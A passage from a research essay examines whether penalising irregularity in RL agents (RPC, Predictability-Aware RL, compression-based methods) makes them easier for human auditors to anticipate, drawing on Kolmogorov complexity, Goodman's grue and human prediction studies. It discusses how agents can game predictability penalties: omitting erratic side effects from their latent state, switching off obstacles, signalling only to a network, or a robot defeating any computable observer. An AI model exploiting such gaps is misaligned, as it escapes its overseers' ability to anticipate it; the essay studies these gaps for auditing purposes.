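Sterkenburg gives a bound on the extra surprise an observer experiences while learning. Suppose the observer starts with several hypotheses about the robot, gives each one a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Then for any hypothesis with starting weight w, the observer's total surprise on any sequence is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the total under that hypothesis. This is because the observer's probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability under that hypothesis.

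Suppose the observer is 99% sure that the robot chooses at random with the 70% and 10% odds, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the 24 possible fixed orders. The correct order then starts with a probability of 1 in 2,400, which rises to 38% after Robot A's first four trips and 99.9% after eight. The observer's total surprise at Robot A is at most log₂ 2,400, or 11.2 bits, however many trips it makes. The same observer's total surprise at Robot B exceeds that, on average, by the ninth trip.

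An observer can learn Robot A's pattern only if they give it some weight at the start. An observer who assumes that each trip is an independent choice gives fixed orders a weight w of zero, which makes log₂(1/w) infinite. They can learn that Robot A uses the four routes equally often, but they will still face 2 bits of uncertainty per trip, so Robot A will always be harder for them to anticipate than Robot B. How readily people notice a pattern like this is an empirical question.

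### Random actions with a penalty of zero

The premise that a low penalty makes behaviour regular also has problems. At each step, RPC adds λ(log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)) to the reward, where m is the latent dynamics model and φ is the encoder. The formula implies three ways this term can differ from how easily a person can anticipate the behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test how much these differences affect what trained agents do.

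One gap comes from the action a, which the model receives before it makes its prediction. The chain rule for entropy divides the uncertainty of a step into two parts:

H(a, z′ | z) = H(a | z) + H(z′ | z, a)

H(a | z) is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take from its current latent state, and H(z′ | z, a) is the uncertainty about the next latent state once the action is known. The model only has to predict the next state given the action. Suppose a robot passes each pillar on the left or the right at random, and each action moves it exactly as the model predicts. The penalty is zero, but someone walking towards the robot has 1 bit of surprise at every pillar.

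RPC limits only the information the agent takes in, and choosing at random requires none. But a swerve surprises an onlooker just as much whether it came from the environment or from a random number generator inside the agent.

Randomness can also enter through the latent state, because the encoder draws z′ from a bell curve and the policy acts on the value drawn. If the model predicts the same bell curve, the average penalty is zero however wide the curve is, so a zero penalty doesn't show that the model made a confident prediction. Eysenbach and colleagues allowed standard deviations from 0.1 to 10 for both the encoder and the model.

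The RPC paper's appendix describes a special case in which the same formula rewards randomness. If the latent state is the action, and the model gives every action the same probability, then log m is a constant. The remaining term, −log φ, averages to the entropy of the agent's choice of action, so the agent gets more reward by acting more randomly. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard approach that encourages exploration. A learned model removes the bonus for randomness but doesn't add a penalty. If two actions are equally good for the task and equally easy to predict from, always choosing one scores the same as choosing between them at random.

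Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise entropy directly, and they discuss a similar gap in their method. During training they replace the true entropy rate with a substitute that depends on the state and the action. If every action has only one possible outcome, the substitute is zero for every policy, even one that acts at random. They prove that the substitute equals the true entropy rate for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and that some such policy achieves the lowest possible entropy rate. They also see it as an advantage that the substitute doesn't discourage the agent from exploring.

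Their result suggests a partial fix for RPC. After training, developers could make the policy always take its most probable action and use the centre of the encoder's bell curve instead of a random draw. The agent would then do the same thing whenever it received the same observation. This policy would differ from the one they trained, so they would have to check that it still did the task well.

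### Side effects outside the latent state

The penalty depends on the world only through the latent state. Suppose an observation has two parts, u and v, and the encoder ignores v, so that φ(z | u, v) = φ(z | u). Then v does not appear in the penalty, no matter how unpredictable it is.

A cleaning robot that trails a power cable might have a latent state that records the robot's position and where the floor is dirty, but not the cable or the furniture. On some passes the cable catches a chair and drags it across the room, and on others it slides past. The moving chairs greatly surprise the people watching them, but the robot's model has almost no surprise because everything it predicts goes as expected.

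The incentive to save bits makes omissions like this more likely. Omitting the advertisements at the junction did no harm, but the agent has the same incentive to omit erratic side effects whenever the task reward doesn't depend on them.

The limit of 0.3 bits per observation is too small for the latent state to record even one new coin toss per step, since each toss takes 1 bit. If the things people watch change unpredictably by more than 0.3 bits per step, the latent state must omit some of that change. Bédard proves the data processing inequality, which implies that no later processing of the latent state alone can recover what it omits.

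Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure entropy in the environment's states, not in learned features. A dragged chair would count in their measure as long as the state included the chairs' positions. This gap therefore affects their method less, although someone still has to decide what the state includes.

### Why the objective cannot prefer readable features

An auditor might try to predict an agent by reading its latent state, and would find this easier if each coordinate stood for something familiar, such as speed or distance from a wall. The RPC objective gives the agent no reason to arrange its features that way. Let f be any smooth, invertible map whose inverse is also smooth, and replace each latent state z with w = f(z). Probability densities change under such a map, because f stretches some regions and squeezes others. If J(z′) is the matrix of derivatives of f at z′, called the Jacobian,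 the new densities are

φ̃(w′ | s′) = φ(z′ | s′) / |det J(z′)|

m̃(w′ | w, a) = m(z′ | z, a) / |det J(z′)|

Both densities are for the same new latent state, so both have the same divisor. It cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other:

log m̃(w′ | w, a) − log φ̃(w′ | s′) = log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)

If the policy converts w back to z before choosing an action, the agent also behaves exactly as before and receives the same return and penalty.

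A change of units is the simplest case. Suppose z is a distance in metres and w is the same distance in centimetres. In centimetres, the same probability is spread over a hundred times as many units, so every density falls to a hundredth of its value. If the encoder's density was 4 and the model's was 1, they become 0.04 and 0.01, so the ratio is still 4 to 1 and the penalty is still 2 bits.

Other maps make the features much harder to read. Suppose one latent state records a robot's position along a wall, x, and its distance from the wall, y, while another records x and y + sin(10x). Both contain the same information, since subtracting sin(10x) from the second coordinate recovers y. But when the robot drives straight along the wall, y stays constant while y + sin(10x) rises and falls, so an auditor who plotted the second coordinate would see what looked like constant weaving. Someone who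 only watched the robot drive would not have this problem.

The cancellation is exact for the general objective but not for the code that Eysenbach and colleagues ran. RPC uses a fixed bell curve to predict the first latent state of an episode, and most maps would change that curve. The encoder and the model output only bell curves with a separate spread for each coordinate. A map like the wave would bend these into other shapes, but shifting, rescaling or reordering the coordinates would not. The networks are also limited in size (two layers of 256 units each in the version without images), so they will learn some arrangements of the features more easily than others. These details favour some features over others, but for reasons of mathematical convenience. A coordinate can have its own spread and be easy for a network to compute without matching anything a person has a word for.

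### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

The trouble with features resembles an older problem about simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints them all, while a million coin tosses usually require a program about as long as the list itself. This measure depends on the programming language, just as the complexity of a robot's behaviour may depend on whether it is described with the robot's features or a person's words.

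The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. For two suitable universal languages U and V (universal languages can express any computation), there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each language. To prove this, take the shortest program for x in V and put an interpreter in front of it, that is, a program in U that runs programs written in V. The result is a program for x in U, longer only by the interpreter and whatever marks where it ends. The same works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on x. Bédard gives Lisp and Python as an example of two such languages.

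In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, supposed that the constant for reasonable languages would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). A difference that small would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* almost independent of the language.

An audit record is much shorter than *War and Peace*. Ten trips with four possible routes each take only 20 bits to write out in full, so a constant of a few hundred bits could make any such record simple in one language and complicated in another. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large and greatly affects estimates for short strings. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that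 the theorem gives no information about how fast estimates in two languages converge as strings get longer.

Sterkenburg explains that if two languages are fixed first and the string then grows, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero, but if the string is fixed first, the difference between two languages chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". An audit is closer to the second case, because the record has a fixed length and training shaped the agent's features without regard to the auditor's vocabulary. The comparison also understates the auditor's difficulty, because it assumes universal languages, and neither a fixed-size neural network nor a person's stock of concepts is one. Some patterns that are simple for one may be impossible to express in the other.

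The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about learning from experience. His example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, uses an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colours for every emerald first examined after t.

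How simple a hypothesis is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition needs green, blue and a date, t. Goodman's answer, which the University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction* also covers, was to add the word "bleen", with the two colours swapped. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, because it means grue before t and bleen afterwards. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this to Kolmogorov complexity. After a run of zeros, the simplest continuation is more zeros in a "natural" programming language, but a switch to ones in a "gruesome" one.

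*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) proposes separating two questions that the riddle combines. The first is how long the description of a particular hypothesis is in a given language. The second is how many bits that language needs to describe an arbitrary hypothesis from a whole class, and how fast this number grows with the size of the problem. The second question is useful for judging a learning method in general, but an auditor assessing a single agent still has to deal with the first.

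An agent could have features like "grue". Suppose a hospital robot passes people on the left while its battery is above 40%, and on the right when it is lower. One of its latent coordinates might be +1 when the robot is on the left with a high battery or on the right with a low one, and −1 otherwise. The robot's behaviour then follows the simplest possible rule, which is to keep this coordinate at +1. Always passing on the left would require the coordinate to flip at 40%, yet a person would consider that the simpler rule. If an auditor watched ten runs, all with a nearly full battery, the observations would fit both rules equally well.

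### How long an auditor would have to watch

Defenders of universal measures of simplicity reply that differences in vocabulary fade with experience. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes the standard view that Bayesian updating overrides any differences due to the description language within a finite number of steps. Neth explains why this is true for ideal predictors that give more weight to strings with shorter programs. By the invariance theorem, each such predictor gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their predictions almost certainly converge as the evidence grows.

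Sterkenburg's bound lets us calculate how many trips are enough to guarantee that an observer's average excess surprise is low. If the observer's starting weight for the true rule is 2^−c, where c is the number of bits it takes to state the rule in the observer's own vocabulary, the total excess surprise is at most c bits, so the average over n trips is at most c/n. Guaranteeing an average below 0.1 bits per trip takes about 112 trips in the four-route example, 3,000 trips for a rule that takes 300 bits to state, and 100,000 trips for one that takes 10,000 bits. At 100 trips a day, this takes roughly a day, a month and almost three years, respectively.

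Average surprise can be low even when the surprise that matters is large, as with the robot that lunges once in a thousand runs. Suppose an observer of the hospital robot assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the battery rule and the rest to the rule that the robot always passes on the left. While the battery stays above 40%, both rules make the same prediction, so the observer cannot learn which is correct. If the battery rule is correct, the first trip with a low battery brings about 10 bits of surprise, which is only about 0.01 bits per trip when averaged over 1,000 trips. Neth similarly argues that convergence in the long run gives no reason to prefer green to grue after any finite number of emeralds.

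The convergence result also depends on ideal predictors that are uncomputable, so no person or machine can calculate their probabilities exactly. Neth shows that computable approximations to them need not converge. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which a robot could carry out. Suppose a robot has a copy of a computable observer model and chooses between two corridors on every trip. It always takes the corridor that the model considers less likely, or the left one if they are equally likely. The observer then has at least 1 bit of surprise on every trip, however long it watches and however it learns. But the robot follows a fixed rule, and a second model that knew the rule would have 0 bits of surprise. Such a robot is unlikely to be built by accident, but the example proves that no computable observer can learn to anticipate every regular agent.

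An auditor can reasonably wait when the agent does the same job thousands of times, mistakes during the trial do little harm, and the trial includes the conditions the agent will meet later. A parcel robot in a closed warehouse could qualify, particularly if the auditor runs its battery down. Simulation can produce the trips faster, but a person still has to watch them or rely on a statistical predictor, whose predictions may differ from a person's. Waiting is a poor option when one bad surprise could do serious harm, or when the important decision comes up only once. The policy also has to stay the same, because if developers retrain the agent halfway through, the old record may no longer describe what it does and the auditor may have to start again.

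## What changed when agents were trained to behave regularly

RPC's penalty covers only what the agent's latent state records. Some other methods penalise irregularity in things an onlooker can see, such as a car's position or a robot's joint movements. They provide the best evidence that training can make an agent visibly regular. But none of the researchers asked people to predict what their agents would do, so each result depends on the network or program used in place of a human observer.

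### Penalising irregular states

Jarne Ornia and colleagues developed Predictability-Aware RL in a paper first released in 2023 and revised in 2025. The agent maximises

expected return − k × entropy rate

where the entropy rate is the average surprise per step for a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and k sets how much reward the agent should give up for regularity. Because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, this average can be built up one state at a time. Suppose a robot spends 80% of its steps in a corridor, where it always moves on to the next square, and 20% at a doorway, where it turns left or right with equal probability. An onlooker expects 0 bits of surprise in the corridor and 1 bit at the doorway, so the entropy rate is 0.2 bits per step. The robot can lower it by visiting the doorway less often or by always turning the same way.

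Standard algorithms can optimise a long-run average if the quantity being averaged depends only on the state and the action. The surprise at the doorway also depends on the policy, because it comes from how the robot chooses. The researchers therefore use the substitute mentioned earlier, which ignores the randomness of the robot's own choices.

The agent estimates the substitute by learning a model that predicts the next state, and its penalty is larger where the model's errors are larger. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct penalty, but their proof assumes a finite number of states, and most of their experiments use continuous ones. The entropy rates they report are averages of the logarithm of the model's squared error. These rates can be negative, so only differences between them are meaningful. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.69 means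 the typical squared error has halved. Like the substitute, the reported rates leave out any randomness in the agent's choices.

A light penalty did little harm to the simulated robots' reward, but a heavy one reduced it a lot. With k at 0.25, the running robot HalfCheetah's reward rose from 5,192 to 5,687, while its entropy rate fell from 0.82 to −0.37. Individual agents varied by over 1,000, so the gain in reward may be due to chance. The trade-off was much worse for Ant, a four-legged robot. With k at 0.5, its reward fell from 3,014 to 1,218, even though it lasted longer before an episode ended, as one would expect of a robot that stays upright but does little. Plots of ten runs per agent show the penalised robots' paths bunched closely together, and an auditor could see that regularity without access to the model.

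Two small navigation tasks gave agents a choice between a regular route and an irregular one. In the first, part of the floor was slippery and gave the robot a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. Ordinary agents crossed it, while agents penalised for irregularity consistently took the dry route around it, as a cautious person might. In the second, the agent could flip a switch that stopped a moving obstacle, which slightly reduced its reward. Ordinary agents dodged the obstacle, while penalised agents consistently used the switch. Stopping the obstacle is sensible when it is a machine, but it shows that an agent can lower its penalty by making its surroundings more regular, so an auditor would want to know beforehand what else the agent could switch off.

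To compare Predictability-Aware RL with RPC, the researchers made RPC's encoder pass states through unchanged, so that its model predicted the robot's actual state. On HalfCheetah, the better of two RPC versions earned 6,004 with an entropy rate of 2.55, while Predictability-Aware RL earned 11,134 with an entropy rate of −0.02. That difference in entropy rate corresponds to a typical squared error about 13 times smaller for Predictability-Aware RL. The researchers call the comparison "merely qualitative" because RPC does not aim to minimise entropy rate. Still, it suggests that limiting the information an agent takes in, as RPC does, is a fairly weak way of making its visible movements regular.

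A third agent in the same test used DDPG, a standard algorithm whose policy always takes the same action in the same state. The simulated physics is also deterministic, so a perfect predictor that knew the current state could predict the agent's motion exactly. Yet DDPG had the worst entropy rate on HalfCheetah, 3.84. The score reflects how hard a motion is for one particular neural network to learn, and a person watching might find different motions hard to predict.

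### The highway and the roundabout

The driving experiments are closer to situations where people have their own expectations. The agent earned reward for keeping to a desired speed among other simulated cars and lost reward for collisions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared their method with PPO, the standard algorithm they had built it on. The highway results were as follows, with speeds in the simulator's units and reward per step calculated as the average reward divided by the average number of steps.

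| Highway agents | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Reward per step | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 18.88 ± 6.74 | 24.4 | 0.77 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Penalty, k = 0.1 | 21.05 ± 4.03 | 28.6 | 0.74 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Penalty, k = 0.5 | 21.03 ± 2.05 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Penalty, k = 1 | 20.89 ± 2.05 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The penalised agents slowed down by about 10% and stopped overtaking. They received less reward at each step, because faster driving was rewarded more, but their episodes lasted longer, probably because fewer ended in a crash. The model's typical squared prediction error fell by nearly half.

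The best evidence in this table that an overseer would benefit is that the spread in reward between episodes fell from 6.74 to 2.05, a measure that doesn't involve the model. Someone who had watched a few drives could therefore forecast the result of the next one much more accurately. A person might also have foreseen the change in driving style. Many people would probably say that a car that had to be predictable would drive slowly and not overtake. RPC's compressed agents had likewise learned to keep their distance.

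In the roundabout, the same objective produced fast driving. One group of penalised agents had an average speed of 3.75 and an entropy rate of −2.13. Other agents, including some with a lighter penalty, had average speeds between 2.65 and 3.09 and entropy rates between −0.23 and −0.55. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agents keep a constant high speed to get through it as fast as possible.

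Speeding up can lower the average surprise per step, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each step inside a roundabout carries 1 bit of surprise and each step outside carries 0.2 bits. A car that drives slowly and spends 20 of 30 steps inside averages 0.73 bits. If it drives fast, the surprise inside might rise to 1.2 bits per step, but it spends only 10 of the 30 steps there, so the average falls to 0.53 bits. On the highway, the other cars are present for the whole drive, so the agent can't reduce its time near them by driving faster.

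A person who had seen only the highway results would probably have guessed wrong about the roundabout, since drivers normally expect a car to slow down there. The rule "spend as little time as possible where things are hard to predict" fits both cases, but applying it requires knowing where the agent's model predicts poorly and whether the agent can leave those places. After watching a few runs, the same person would find the fast agents easier to anticipate, because their average speed varied by only 0.05 and a constant speed is easy to extrapolate.

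The fast agents' speed was predictable, but the outcome of their drives seems to have been less so. Their reward was 17.99 ± 13.34, lower on average than the other agents' 22.53 to 29.26 and slightly more variable. Their episodes averaged 23 steps but varied by nearly 18. The lengths should have been more alike if every car had crossed the roundabout quickly and safely, so some episodes may have ended in collisions, which the table does not count separately. If so, an overseer could have known exactly how fast the car would go without knowing whether it would crash. Lower entropy went with more consistent outcomes on the highway but less consistent ones in the roundabout, so an auditor would have to check the outcomes directly.

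### Making actions easy to compress

Saanum and colleagues penalise irregular actions instead of irregular states. They start from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness during training. One version of their method uses LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program that replaces repeated stretches of data with pointers to earlier copies. After each action, the agent loses reward according to how much that action lengthens the compressed record of its recent actions, so it loses little reward for repeating an earlier pattern.

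The LZ4 version learned faster than SAC on most of the eight simulated control tasks and matched it on the rest. Favouring regular behaviour therefore didn't slow learning here, which makes sense because walking and running are repetitive anyway. The other version replaces LZ4 with a neural network that learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones. On the hopping, running and walking tasks, it reached only about three quarters of the LZ4 version's return, but its behaviour was visibly simpler. It sent some joints a constant command throughout an episode and switched others back and forth between two extremes. An onlooker might well find such a robot easier to follow because there are fewer joints to keep track of.

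Saanum and colleagues note that the agent can also gain by giving signals that make its next actions easier for the sequence model to predict. This resembles legible motion, except that the signal only has to improve the network's predictions. If the network had learned to associate a slight twitch of an ankle with a change of pace, the twitch would be enough, though a person might never notice it.

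LZ4 cannot learn such a code, because its rules are fixed and public. But it detects only repetition. When a motor command rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.03, LZ4 finds almost nothing to copy, though most people could continue the series at once. On the running task, LZ4 could also search as many as 100 past actions, each with six joint commands. It can compactly encode a repeated pattern of 600 numbers, which no spectator could hold in mind.

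The closest these experiments came to an outside observer was a test in which a predictor had to act without observations. The trained agent chose the first 15 actions of an episode, and the predictor had to generate the rest from those alone. The learned network generally did best. LZ4, a generic compression program that had not been trained on those robots, came close on the running and walking tasks when it was made to favour actions that compressed well. The first 15 actions therefore contained enough of the pattern for a generic program to continue it usefully. However, the researchers scored the reward that the continuation earned, so a different gait that also moved the robot forward would have scored well without matching what the agent would have done.

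A later method also penalises irregular actions but gives its predictor much more to work with. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, reduce the number of bits needed to describe an agent's actions for someone who already knows the whole sequence of latent states. At each step the agent receives

r + α log q(a | z, z′, a₋)

where r is the task reward, a is the action, a₋ is the action before it, z and z′ are the latent states before and after the action, and q is the probability that a learned predictor gives to the action. The method earned the highest average score on all six simulated walking, running and standing tasks. On Humanoid Walk it scored 479, compared with 317 for SAC and 53 for RPC.

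The predictor infers each action with access to z′, the latent state that follows it, whereas a bystander has to anticipate the action before it happens. If the latent state after a robot passes a pillar shows which side it took, the predictor can identify the action with certainty. A robot that chooses left or right at random is then penalised no more than one that always keeps left. The predictor also uses features that the agent learned for itself, so people can see the actions but not the features used to measure how regular they are.

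You and colleagues did check their results with a program that had no part in the training. They recorded states and actions, rounded them to one decimal place and compressed the files with bzip2, another common compression program. Their agents produced the smallest files on average across five tasks. Pictures of their walking robot show a repeating cycle of four phases, while the ordinary agent's gait was erratic. This is good evidence that the visible motion was regular, and it does not rely on the agent's own predictor.

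It is less clear how much of that regularity a developer can have without losing performance. On Walker Walk, raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the file size by only 2%, and raising it to 0.01 halved it. The main experiments used 0.0001 for this task and 0.00001 for the others. The paper reports only the file size for the most compressible walker, which was trained with an α 100 times higher than the one that produced the good scores. You et al. acknowledge that a preference for simple behaviour can hurt in tasks such as poker, which reward being unpredictable, and they leave tasks involving people to future work.

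Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, simplified the agent's model rather than its behaviour. They trained a model in which an action changes the latent state in much the same way wherever the agent is, just as pressing the accelerator usually makes a car speed up. This improved long-range prediction in five of six test environments. The exception was the video game Pong, where the opponent's paddle moves regardless of what the agent does. The uniformity is in the latent state, however. People would find the agent easier to understand if its actions had equally uniform effects in terms they use.

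Developers of language models have a reason to want less regularity during training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that many common training algorithms already make a model's attempts at a problem less varied, which limits what it can discover. Models that kept more variety performed better and were easier to train further on new tasks. Developers may still be able to produce predictable agents by allowing variety in training and removing it afterwards. Saanum and colleagues did something similar when they trained with a bonus for randomness and tested with the random draws switched off.

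### People also act on limited information

So far, the case that people would find these agents easy to anticipate rests on compression programs and neural networks. Policy compression, a theory from psychology, might connect that case to people. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman argued in 2021 that people save mental effort by letting their actions depend on only part of what they know about a situation. Saanum and colleagues cite this work and say the theory explains why people group actions into chunks. The argument is that if human behaviour is itself compressed, people should find compressed behaviour natural in a robot.

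The theory measures a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions,

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who cannot see the state, and H(A | S) is what remains for someone who can. Suppose a robot turns left at a green signal and right at a red one, and the two signals are equally common. Its policy has a complexity of 1 bit, and a person who sees the signal and knows the rule can predict every turn. If the robot ignores the signal and tosses a coin, the complexity falls to zero, but now nobody can predict its turns. A robot that always turns left also has a complexity of zero, and anyone can predict it after a short while. A low value therefore fits both the most predictable robot and the least predictable one.

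In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) found something like the coin-tossing case in their simulations. They trained agents to cross two small grid worlds with dangerous squares, and penalised them for choosing actions that differed from their overall habits. Agents with simpler policies earned less reward and varied more from one training run to the next. Wu and Sims connect this to choices that were more random and depended less on where the agent was. This may be a realistic model of human learning, since people under mental load also make careless choices. For an auditor, though, the result means that compressing an agent's policy can make the agent less consistent.

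Wu and Sims also use the information needed to depart from habit to predict reaction times. They build on experiments by William Hick, in which people's reaction times rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to choose a response. In the simulations, heavily compressed agents had short predicted reaction times except near hazards and goals, where mistakes had serious consequences. This pattern is plausible for people, but the study includes no human data, and Wu and Sims arbitrarily chose the constants that convert information into time.

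Even if the theory is right about how people choose their own actions, they may not find it easy to predict another agent's. In this model, an action requires little information when it is close to the agent's own habits, whatever an onlooker expects. Sharing a limit on information therefore does not make the agent's behaviour match the onlooker's expectations.

The argument is more convincing about learning. People have limited attention and memory, so a policy that depends on one visible fact, such as whether a door is open, should take them fewer observations to learn than one that depends on ten. Researchers could test this by showing people agents that perform equally well but respond to different numbers of visible features. The benefit depends on people noticing the same facts the agent uses, because people also ignore things to save effort. Someone who passes the hospital robot every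 day may have stopped noticing its battery light, and so may not expect the robot to change sides when its charge drops below 40%.

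## How well people predict agents they have watched

The hope that people will find regular agents easy to anticipate depends on people being able to learn any consistent pattern they see often enough. If they can, an odd gait or route should surprise them only at first, and the harm from mismatched expectations should shrink as they keep watching.

The assumption is plausible, since people learn new languages and adjust to each other's habits. Experiments with robots, game characters and language models only partly support it.

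### Learning how a robot reaches

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), returned to HERB, the robot whose reach different people had expected to take quite different forms. They now asked whether people could learn to predict HERB by watching it. The robot reached for a bottle on a table with its right arm, and a planning program chose the arm's path ξ by minimising a fixed cost:

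C[ξ] = ∫ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt + λ C_obs[ξ]

ξ(t) is the arm's joint angles at time t. The first term adds up the squared speeds of the joints, so it favours short, smooth movements. The second term grows as the arm gets closer to obstacles, and λ sets its weight. The rule never changed, so the same starting position, bottle position and obstacles always led to the same path. The behaviour therefore had zero entropy, and any surprise people felt came from a mismatch between what they predicted and what the arm did.

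The researchers made the learning task as easy as they could. They divided the table into a grid of 15 bottle positions and showed people videos of the robot reaching to 13 of them, from the simplest reach to the most complex. They told people to learn how the robot moved. Twenty-five people, recruited online, took the same test before and after the videos. It had six situations: two from the videos, two with a different starting position or an extra obstacle, and two with the bottle in positions the videos had left out. In each situation, people looked at a picture of the robot, imagined how it would move and described the movement. They then watched three videos and chose the one that matched their prediction, or "none". The paths in the three videos always differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow, so a wrong choice would matter to someone working next to the robot.

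Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three videos. Even in situations people had already watched, accuracy reached only 84%, and it did not improve for the bottle positions left out of the training. Participants were nevertheless confident that they could now predict the robot, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7.

Dragan and Srinivasa then made HERB move less naturally by reweighting the joints in the first term of its cost function. The new weights penalised shoulder movement lightly and wrist movement heavily, which is the reverse of how people reach. The new motion was as regular as the old one, since it still came from a single fixed rule. But a new group of 24 people chose the true path only 34% of the time before training, about what guessing would give, and 48% after it. Even then, they predicted this motion less accurately than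 the first group had predicted the natural one before any training. For an observer model that gives the true path a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, the path's surprisal fell from 1.56 to 1.06 bits for the unnatural motion, and from 0.69 to 0.38 bits for the natural one.

People also kept expecting the natural motion after seeing the robot move differently. In tests that offered the natural path as an option, people chose it in 48% of answers after training. They chose the robot's actual path in 43%, up from 29% before training.

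The researchers repeated the unnatural condition with 13, 21 and 29 training videos, with 25 people for each number, and found that more videos did not raise final accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with 29 videos, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of two analyses and could be due to chance. Sterkenburg's bound implies that people who gave the robot's actual rule some weight from the start should have kept improving, so perhaps the participants never considered it. However, 29 short videos are not many, and people who worked beside the robot for a month might do better.

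A final experiment tested how people would act on their new expectations. Sixteen people stood beside the real robot, as close as they could while feeling sure its arm would not hit them. Before watching any videos, they stood about 84 cm from the arm, which could reach as far as 114 cm. Afterwards they stood 19 cm closer. The average distance was close to the safe distance, but five of the eight people who had watched the natural motion stood too near, as did three of the eight who had watched the unnatural one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because people keep their distance from it. Groups of eight are too small to establish that, but the result shows that people can become bolder around a robot without becoming accurate enough to be safe.

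These experiments come closest to directly testing whether people can learn to anticipate any regular agent. People repeatedly watched a robot that followed a fixed rule, and the test included new situations. Someone auditing a self-predictable policy is in roughly the same position. The comparison also separates regularity from naturalness, because the two motions differed only in how natural they were.

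The groups in these experiments were small, and in all but the last experiment people watched videos for less than an hour. Choosing among three paths is easier than forecasting one unaided, and taking the test beforehand may have taught people what to look for, so the true gains could be smaller. HERB had no learned latent model. The researchers chose its cost functions by hand, and chose the second because its motion would look unnatural. The experiment therefore shows that people can find a regular motion hard to learn, but not how often a method like RPC would produce one.

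### Teaching by contrast

Seeing only correct paths may also have held back HERB's audience. *Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) draws on variation theory, an account of classroom learning in which people grasp a concept by seeing examples of it next to non-examples.

In a study by Horter and colleagues, a robot arm turned its joints one at a time, starting with the wrist. In each test, people chose among videos of this motion, a similar one that started with the shoulder, and a natural reach. People who had received no teaching were right 2% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed at random, because about 90% of their answers picked the natural reach. Their wrong expectation made perfectly regular behaviour harder to anticipate than random behaviour would be.

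Another group first watched the arm reach for 14 targets and scored 52.4%. A third group saw only seven targets, but for each one they watched the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side, with the correct one marked. They scored 70.2%. In situations new to them, they scored 72.4%, compared with 50.0% for the group that had seen only correct examples.

Horter and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. With around 20 people in each group, the overall difference had a p-value of 0.08. The difference in new situations had a p-value of 0.01, but the published figures imply a one-sided test that counted each person twice. The third group had an advantage in the test, because one of the two wrong answers was a motion they had already learned to reject. But that group had seen half as many targets, so the choice of examples may matter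 more than the number.

An auditor could compare contrasting runs of the hospital robot that changes sides when its battery runs low. The auditor would learn more from seeing one pass with a full battery next to one with a low battery than from watching a hundred passes with a full battery, but would first have to suspect that the battery mattered. If the rule depended on a latent coordinate that nobody had named, it would be hard to know which two runs to compare.

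### Rules that fit in a sentence

People may have learned HERB's cost function poorly because few could put it into words. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people predict agents with much simpler rules. Ten agents each followed a short program to move around a small grid containing walls and coloured blocks. One went left until it hit a wall and then right until it hit a wall, and another carried a green block to a corner. People watched three complete runs by an agent and the first 20 steps of a fourth, then predicted its next five actions, with six possible actions at each step.

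The paper compares people with ROTE, a method that uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain what the agent has done so far. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits those actions, then combines the programs' predictions. When predicting several steps ahead, it got 52% of the actions right, compared with 17% for guessing. People's scores did not differ significantly from ROTE's. This suggests that people made many mistakes even though the rules were short and the participants had seen three full examples, but it doesn't establish that people and ROTE were equally accurate.

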